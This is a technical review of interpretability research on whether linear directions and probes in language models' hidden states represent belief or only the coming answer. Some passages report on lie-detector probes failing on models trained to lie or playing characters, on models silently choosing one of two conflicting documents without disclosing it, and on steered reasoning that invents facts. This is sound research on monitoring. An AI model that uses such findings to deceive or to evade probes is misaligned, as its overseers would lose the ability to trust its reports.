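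In one experiment, researchers fitted a direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation in the prompt, pushing the hidden state along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely for questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, the push had the same effect with and without the conversation. If an experimenter fits an answer direction on short prompts and removes it from the difference vector in a long one, the vector may therefore still contain information about the answer.

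### Hidden states that disagree with the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026) report in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that probes on the hidden state at the decision token can recover a different answer from the one the model is about to give. This would be impossible if the hidden state encoded only the coming answer. They used questions from CLadder, a collection of short stories about cause and effect, and focused on 80 prompts that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained each probe on ordinary stories and applied it unchanged to the 80 prompts.

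In nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer the story supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own "Yes" or "No" was right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Applying the model's final normalisation and output vectors directly to the earlier hidden states gave the right answer between 50% and 58.3% of the time, so the probes weren't detecting an answer already in the output's coordinates.

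In several models, a bias toward answering "Yes" explains the wrong answers more simply than the return to common sense that Ding and Zhang propose. "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B gave that answer every time, so their accuracy was 47.5%, and Mistral-7B gave it 95% of the time. A fixed bias can mask a signal that would otherwise affect the answer, so the gap between the signal and the answer is real, but it needn't involve a conflict between the story and learned knowledge.

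The probe's score of 96.9% may also overstate its success because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the format of the question partly gave away the label. Probes trained separately on each of five phrasings all scored at least 95%, but a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67.2% on the others. Ding and Zhang rely more on a controlled test with six kinds of causal story, in which the probe for Qwen2.5-14B made no errors. The model's own answers in that test were also all correct, so the test supports the claim that the hidden state encodes the causal relation, but not the claim that the model's answer differs from what the hidden state encodes.

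Changing the answer format nearly closed the gap. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on ordinary yes/no questions about the cause, but 98.8% when choosing between two lettered options, one for each causal direction. The model could therefore express what the probe detected when it was given lettered options.

The interventions, all at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, gave mixed results. Removing the direction eliminated 96.3% of the divergence between the next-word probabilities for paired prompts, compared with 31.7% for a control direction from nonsense stories. Changing only the state's component along the original direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the entire state with one from a matched ordinary story corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1%). Layer 27 is near the end of this 28-layer model, so the replacement may mainly have transferred the ordinary story's answer.

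The choice of comparison also affects a broader claim about hidden knowledge. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted a mean-difference direction to right and wrong answers from fifty questions. They used it to choose among candidate answers, and compared this with choosing the candidate whose text had the highest length-adjusted probability under the model. On ARC-Challenge, using the direction raised accuracy from about 46% to 59% in Llama-3.1-8B and from about 48% to 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%.

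The probability of an answer's wording is a poor measure of which answers a model can give, because it also depends on how common the words are. Having the model choose a lettered option would be a stricter comparison, and doing so nearly closed the gap for Ding and Zhang. The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on which questions were used to fit the direction. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to ARC questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA's own questions raised it by at least 38. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, but the second direction might also reflect how TruthfulQA's right answers are phrased. The method failed on free text. When a direction fitted to ARC questions was used to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question,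 accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five.

Ding and Zhang's lettered choice shows that a probe's result can differ from one particular answer even when the probe contains only information the model could output. Experimenters using contrast pairs should therefore ask for the verdict in several formats before attributing a difference to hidden stance.

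Studies of error detection also find that hidden states and outputs contain much of the same information about errors, though not all of it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how well probes detect a model's mistakes. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, where the output-based detector was already close to perfect, it rose by at most 0.004.

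### Answers that form before the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The last token before the reasoning then comes dozens or hundreds of tokens before the answer, so its hidden state doesn't have to encode the next word of the answer, though it can still encode which answer is coming.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, read the colon of "Let's think step by step:" in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They computed the mean difference between prompts that eventually led to "yes" and prompts that eventually led to "no". The letters for the two options varied at random, so the direction couldn't simply encode a letter. These are the AUCs on new questions:

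| Task | Lowest of the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

<br>

Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly. If its errors were equally common for both answers, a perfect detector of actual truth would predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.88. The direction's AUC was 0.999, so it also predicted the wrong answers. This result rules out actual truth as the property the direction encodes. It doesn't distinguish the planned answer from the model's own assessment, because a model with a mistaken assessment will plan a mistaken answer.

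Cox and colleagues then added the direction to the hidden states throughout the written reasoning. This reversed answers more often than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length, especially in the two largest models. When it led to a wrong answer, the model typically either invented a supporting fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. An invented fact could come from a changed assessment or from an attempt to justify a fixed answer. Drawing the wrong conclusion from true facts fits better with the direction changing only the answer.

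Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, similarly found that a linear probe could sometimes predict, before the first word of reasoning, whether a model would call an external tool. Shifting the model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test.

Models don't always settle on an answer early. The low scores for logical deduction suggest that models work out much of the answer while writing. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of its reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a classifier that read only the text. By the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUC had reached 0.976. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found an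 intermediate pattern in which reasoning models often moved from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stopped writing.

A probe that reads an answer from a model's hidden states may be detecting the candidate the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes the two. A probe predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it, but scored 0.857 one token before. Probes placed before earlier mentions of candidates predicted the next name much better than the final answer. This pattern isn't general, because with another model and task, probes predicted the final answer better than the next name.

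At the decision token of a contrast pair, the model's final verdict is also the next word. In the New York prompt, the full stop after the label comes before the question, so a difference at that full stop can't encode a verdict on the question. If the direction from that full stop also separates the two prompts at the decision token, the separation is less likely to come from the answer alone. A failure to transfer would be weak evidence either way, since truth directions can rotate between a full stop and a decision token.

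### Choosing silently between two documents

An answer direction can also be more abstract than any particular word. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one example, the first document dates Irish independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. The models often answered from one document without mentioning the disagreement.

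Assefa and Cho took the mean difference between hidden states for answers from the second document and answers from the first. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this direction identified the chosen document with an AUC of 0.994 on new questions. The answers differed from question to question, so the direction couldn't represent particular answer words. It also followed the chosen document when the two documents swapped places. Pushing hidden states along it raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered the share to 32.2%. Random directions left it almost unchanged. In Gemma 3 1B, the direction identified the chosen document nearly as accurately, but pushing along it changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 cases.

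The 0.994 result came from hidden states averaged over the tokens where Qwen wrote its answer. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt. The choice may form late, or the direction may partly detect which document's text the model is reproducing. In either case, the Qwen result is weak evidence about the hidden state at the decision token.

The hidden states also carried a separate, weaker signal of whether the model would mention the disagreement. In Qwen, this signal was most readable at layer 17, just before the response began, while the choice of document was most readable at layer 13. The AUC was 0.767 for any mention of the conflict and 0.855 for responses that mentioned it without choosing a side. Assefa and Cho also tested 109 prompts that had produced one-sided answers despite asking the model to report conflicts. Pushing the hidden states along the disclosure direction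 made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of these cases, and adding a second direction against taking sides raised this to 46.

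## What would make a direction a representation of belief

A direction could survive every change of wording and answer format and still not represent a belief. An experimenter who claims that it does needs an argument with five premises of its own:

1. The two prompts of a contrast pair differ only in how the model takes the statement they label, so the difference vector encodes epistemic stance.
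2. The same direction works for statements on other subjects and in other wordings.
3. Its readings for related propositions fit together as beliefs should.
4. The model uses what lies along the direction to produce its answers.
5. Whatever meets these conditions is a representation of belief.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling a representation "belief-like". They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting people's beliefs don't work on language models. You can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick happens, but a language model can't collect the money. However, researchers can measure and change its hidden states exactly.

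| Requirement | What it demands | How to measure it on contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer. | Fit the direction on labelled statements, then score plain true and false ones. |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and probability, cover combinations of sentences, and survive rephrasing. | Compare a labelled statement with its negation, a paraphrase and a conjunction. |
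| Uniformity | One way of decoding works on every subject. | Change the subject while keeping the direction, its sign and the threshold fixed. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. | Shift the hidden state at the statement and ask questions that depend on it. |

All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no pass mark.

### A belief that cancels out

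Earlier controls address the worry that a contrast pair isolates a label word or an upcoming answer. But even with a perfectly controlled pair, subtraction removes the model's own assessment of the statement along with its topic, leaving the effect of being told "correct" or "incorrect".

A defender can reply that how a belief changes is also evidence of it. If the model represents its confidence in statements on one internal scale, then calling a statement false should move the hidden state down that scale, and the direction of movement is the direction of the scale. The accuracy requirement makes this testable. The experimenter fits the direction on labelled statements, then uses it to score sentences without labels. If the scores separate true sentences from false ones, labels and learned knowledge move hidden states along a common line; otherwise, the direction probably records only what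 is stated in the text.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because it is hard to know what a model should conclude from most of the internet. Contrast pairs make it easier to judge what a model should conclude about some statements. When a prompt describes a picture that the model can't see, the label is nearly all the evidence there is, so a reasonable model should mostly accept it. For a statement about December in New York, the label has to be weighed against everything the model learned in training.

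### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), shows how a direction can seem to generalise when it doesn't. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which had classified statements on unfamiliar subjects well, and tested them on negated sentences. They report that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

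Experimenters can fix that failure by adding negations to the training data. Problems with the labels are harder to fix. Training a probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and for those statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". A probe for any of these properties would score equally well. Telling them apart requires statements on which truth and common opinion differ, but the experimenter's labels for those statements are often disputable.

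Contrast pairs avoid part of this problem because a prompt can label any claim correct or incorrect. For example, no one knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. If a direction fitted on school science still separates the two labels for the claim that it does, common belief can't explain the separation. However, this test only measures whether the direction tracks what the prompt states to be true. To show that the direction also captures the model's own assessment rather than popular opinion, an experimenter would need unlabelled misconceptions that the model is known to reject.

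The evidence for uniformity is also mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses its sign between subjects as two decoding schemes. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that plain and negated city sentences have different truth directions. Bürger and colleagues later found a general direction that removed some of that conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein would also accept a more elaborate scheme, such as one that reads complex sentences at later layers. That is sensible, but the experimenter should fix the scheme before seeing the test data, because a sufficiently flexible scheme could make almost any collection of directions look uniform.

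A harder test uses models that hold a known belief and say the opposite. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models and used their written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, all four lie detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were readable there. Probes that work on prompted lies can therefore fail when the belief and the motive for hiding it come from training.

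### Why coherence is too easy to satisfy

Suppose the label "incorrect" lowers a probe's reading for "December is during the winter for New York" to 0.2. Coherent readings would then be 0.8 for "December is not during the winter for New York", 0.2 for a paraphrase of the original statement, and at most 0.2 for "December is during the winter for New York and Paris is in France". Schouten and colleagues found only limited coherence of this general kind between premises and conclusions.

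Passing a coherence test on its own would be weak evidence that a direction represents belief, because many other things are coherent too. The facts of a well-constructed fictional world follow the same logic as real facts, and so do the opinions of a consistent character.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this point for CCS, the method that looks for opposite scores on the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

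$$\left[1-h-(1-h)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

For any property of the prompts, a probe that tracks it can achieve a perfect CCS loss. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property. Researchers tested what CCS finds in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then training probes that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

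In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topic of a text. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new company texts that she had not answered questions about, almost half the CCS probes predicted the answer she would give.

Farquhar and colleagues note that they can't be sure their probes track anyone's opinion. In the experiment where Alice states her view of a film, the probe might only detect whether the word she uses, such as "positive", matches the one in the supplied answer. Prompts that label a premise and then supply a verdict have the same weakness, since the probe might only detect that both the label and the verdict contain the word "correct". Including conclusions that the premise contradicts guards against this problem. If the probe only detected matching words, calling a premise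 correct would raise the score of every conclusion, but Schouten and colleagues found that it lowered the scores of contradicted ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein respond by applying the requirements together. A direction that tracks "banana" fails on accuracy, as does one that tracks truth in a fictional world. A direction that tracks "true and believed by most Westerners" still passes both tests on most usable data, so ruling it out depends largely on the use requirement.

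### Why detecting and steering can come apart

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) applied all four requirements to their own truth classifiers, which they used to test whether models that deny being sentient internally assess the denial as true. The classifiers read the final token of each question. To keep the classifiers from just predicting the model's output, Kaiser and Enderby included prompts that told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No", along with questions about dangerous knowledge that models are trained to deny having. They found no clear evidence that the denials of sentience were untruthful.

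They judge that their classifiers meet the use requirement, because one type gave stable readings when models answered deceptively and because the classifiers detected false denials. This is good evidence that the readings don't merely copy the output. But the use requirement also says that what the classifiers read must help produce the output, and only an intervention can test that.

The distinction is easy to see in a simple linear case. Let $r$ be a vector of length one that later layers use to compute a score $r\cdot h$ for some behaviour. Pushing the hidden state a distance $\alpha$ along a direction $d$ of length one changes this score by

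$$r\cdot(h+\alpha d) - r\cdot h = \alpha\,(r\cdot d)$$

If $d$ is perpendicular to $r$, the push does nothing, even if projections onto $d$ classify every prompt perfectly.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on the last prompt token separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

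Two directions were built from the model's output vectors, one for detection and one for control. The detection direction runs from confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" to cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The control direction runs from openings such as "Yes" to refusals such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The mean-difference direction between questions about invented and real things also detected perfectly, and its cosine with the control direction was −0.06. Pushing hidden states along the mean-difference direction made the model refuse less often, but pushing them along the detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

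The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which Galeone and colleagues describe as a consistent signature of the gap. The choice of words could account for much of it. "I" is on the cautious side of one list and the refusing side of the other, "The" is on the opposite side of both, and "It" is on the cautious side of one and the compliant side of the other. The detection lists have five words each and the control lists four, so each shared word contributes 1/20 in one direction or the other. If all the output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

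$$\frac{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}-\frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

Real output vectors don't meet those conditions exactly, but the result suggests that the two directions are even less related than the 0.12 implies.

A low cosine also doesn't predict that steering will fail. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that both detected and removed a formatting habit, the code markers that Gemma puts around structured data. This direction was nearly perpendicular to a mean-difference direction for the same habit. Formatting differed from refusal in that its steering direction also detected the habit almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUC of only about 0.7.

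They also tried turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction. On harder questions, pushing along the turned direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. They didn't test the original direction on these questions. In a smaller comparison, it led to refusals for 17 of 20 inventions, compared with 18 for the turned direction, so the turn may have contributed little to the improvement.

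### Steering more than the target

When steering does work, it may change more than the experimenter intended. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this for a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played a friend in a casual chat and was asked whether it agreed with the user's opinion. Each of 25 topics appeared twice, with the user holding opposite opinions, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, the model mostly agreed with both.

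Buchan subtracted the average hidden state before agreement from the average before disagreement, using layer 8 at the last token before the answer. Adding twice this vector reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements of settled fact, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The usual test measures only agreement with false statements, so it would not have shown this, because the model already rejected claims such as "the Earth is flat".

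The side effect depended on the prompt. With half the push, agreement with correct facts fell by only 3% in the friendly chat, but it fell from 100% to 70% on the same questions with a neutral prompt.

The two kinds of agreement had different hidden states, whose main directions of variation overlapped about half as much as those of randomly divided groups (0.153 against 0.317, where 1 is identical). But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both. Buchan concludes that a representation may be readable without being "writable", at least by adding one vector at one layer. The result comes from a single model, and changing individual attention heads might be more selective.

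The same kind of two-sided test would suit contrast pairs. After the December statement, an experimenter could ask both "Is December cold in New York?" and "Is December warm in New York?" Pushing a belief direction towards "false" should make "yes" less likely for the first question and more likely for the second. Pushing a general agreement direction towards "disagree" would make "yes" less likely for both.

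Questions that repeat the statement are too easy a test of whether the model uses the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If shifting the hidden state along the direction makes "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false, the model should start recommending something else, such as a newspaper. They also point out that use is hard to test in general, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so the behaviour a belief should produce depends on what the model is trying to do.

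Reporting a fact and reasoning from it can depend on different parts of the hidden state. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models an object's colour and a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. One subspace controlled the colour the model reported, and another controlled the person it inferred. An experimenter who measures only one of these could therefore miss an intervention's failure to affect the other.

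### One stored value for belief and reality

A direction could pass every test so far and still represent the beliefs of someone other than the model, such as a character it is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight published lie-detection probes stopped flagging falsehoods reliably when models played characters who reject plain facts.

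The companion study *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examined how models keep a character's belief apart from the facts. A typical prompt reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual cup. Steele and colleagues searched for small subspaces of the hidden state that control the answer. Their method learns a subspace where swapping in the contents from another prompt changes the answer to the one that prompt supports.

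They found two mechanisms at different positions. At the colour word, a subspace they call a value slot stores the value, such as "blue". A subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as well, and vice versa. The effect carried over at 87% to 95% of full strength in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The slot therefore doesn't determine whether a colour is believed or real.

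That selection happens at the end of the question, in what they call a router. To test it, they copied part of the hidden state from a prompt about a different object in a different colour. If the copied part stored a colour, the answer should have changed to that colour. Instead, in every case, the answer switched from the original cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, or the reverse. The belief router and the reality router were largely separate, and each had at most 16% of its normal effect when applied to the other's task. Removing the matching router from OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero and about reality from 100% to 2%.

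To see what this implies for a search for one belief direction, code blue as +1 and red as −1. Let $v_A$ be the colour Anna believes, $v_R$ the real colour, and $s$ equal to 1 for a question about Anna and 0 for one about reality. The answer is

$$s\,v_A + (1-s)\,v_R$$

The effect of each stored colour depends on the question, so no fixed weighting of $v_A$, $v_R$ and $s$ gives the right answer in every case. A direction at the colour word can encode "blue" without encoding who believes the object is blue. At the decision token, the router has already made its selection, so a single direction can encode the result. But that result is the answer to this particular question, so it is again difficult to tell whether the direction represents a belief or only an answer.

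A label such as "Incorrect" in a contrast pair could change what the model stores about December, or it could leave that content alone and change whether the model answers from the text or from its own knowledge. The difference vector at the decision token could look the same in both cases. Exchanging states separately at the statement and at the decision token would help distinguish the two cases. Steele and colleagues tested colours and materials but not labels, so we don't yet know which account applies.

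Their results also give a reason for caution about probes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the subspace that controlled the answer didn't depend on that information. An experimenter who probed only that position would find an excellent "belief versus reality" direction with no demonstrated role in how the model separates the two.

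The companion study found that models use much the same router for belief as for paintings, counterfactuals and the past. Across three model families, a subspace trained on one kind of context controlled the others at 71% to 89% of full strength, and the results for belief were similar to the rest. A direction fitted to "Anna believes" may therefore represent something broader than belief, such as "not according to the actual world".

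### The case for calling it belief

Critics reject the last premise because they think a system trained to predict the next word can't have beliefs, whatever its hidden states look like. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people who track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth may also help a model predict text.

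A better objection is that a supposition can do much of what a belief does. A model that supposes December is a summer month can draw coherent conclusions and use them in its answers. Unlike a supposition, though, a belief normally persists when the context changes. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require stability over time, partly because models may legitimately learn from their prompts. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw during role-play make this question pressing.

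Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, argue that models form beliefs and act on them. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt and guides the model's behaviour. To measure its strength, they copy a hidden state into the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" in place of "x", let the model continue, and check whether the text names the concept. The concept's belief dominance is the share of hidden states that pass this check, averaged over layers and positions while the model reasons.

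They gave models false claims such as that the capital of France is New York, and subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. The results for two larger models follow the source's reliability:

| What precedes the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city." | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
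| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning New York had a much smaller effect than claiming it was the capital, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word. Strengthening the answer the model hadn't chosen shifted its preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50% by chance. These figures include shifts that didn't change the final answer.

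The models also had some access to these states. Given 30 labelled examples, they classified the dominance of their own answers as low, middle or high with 42% to 54% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Strengthening "New York" inside Gemma, without changing the text, raised the share of "high" reports for that answer from 17% to 47%.

This is evidence for use, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define belief less strictly than Herrmann and Levinstein do. They say a belief in their sense needn't be something the model holds to be true. A representation of "New York", for example, is a concept, which can't be true or false by itself. Their results therefore support belief-guided behaviour in a functional sense, but don't identify a representation that marks statements as true.

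Another affirmative argument does without hidden states. On the interpretationist view in philosophy, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well it does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, which were screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, 16 prompts asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 could explain all 16 responses. For a yes/no decision $j$, they assumed

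$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fixed for each prompt and stay the same across cases. A model's choices can therefore look inconsistent even though they follow from $z$. Suppose $z$ is 0.60 and a betting prompt has $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$. The model accepts the bet only about 45% of the time, even if a probability of 0.60 makes it a good one.

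For the most capable models, a $z$ inferred from one group of responses ranked the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

A model's behaviour can therefore be organised as if by a belief, but this doesn't show that any direction represents that belief. The method would be useful alongside contrast pairs. An experimenter could infer $z$ for a labelled statement from the model's answers to many kinds of question, then check whether the projection at the decision token predicts $z$, including for questions whose answers use different words.

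Smolin and Wilder also address whose belief $z$ is. They let a model reason about a case, then started several continuations from the same point and compared the beliefs inferred from them. The beliefs had changed meaningfully over the course of the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that, at least in such cases, it is useful to attribute a belief to one running instance of the model, with its particular text so far, rather than to the underlying network.
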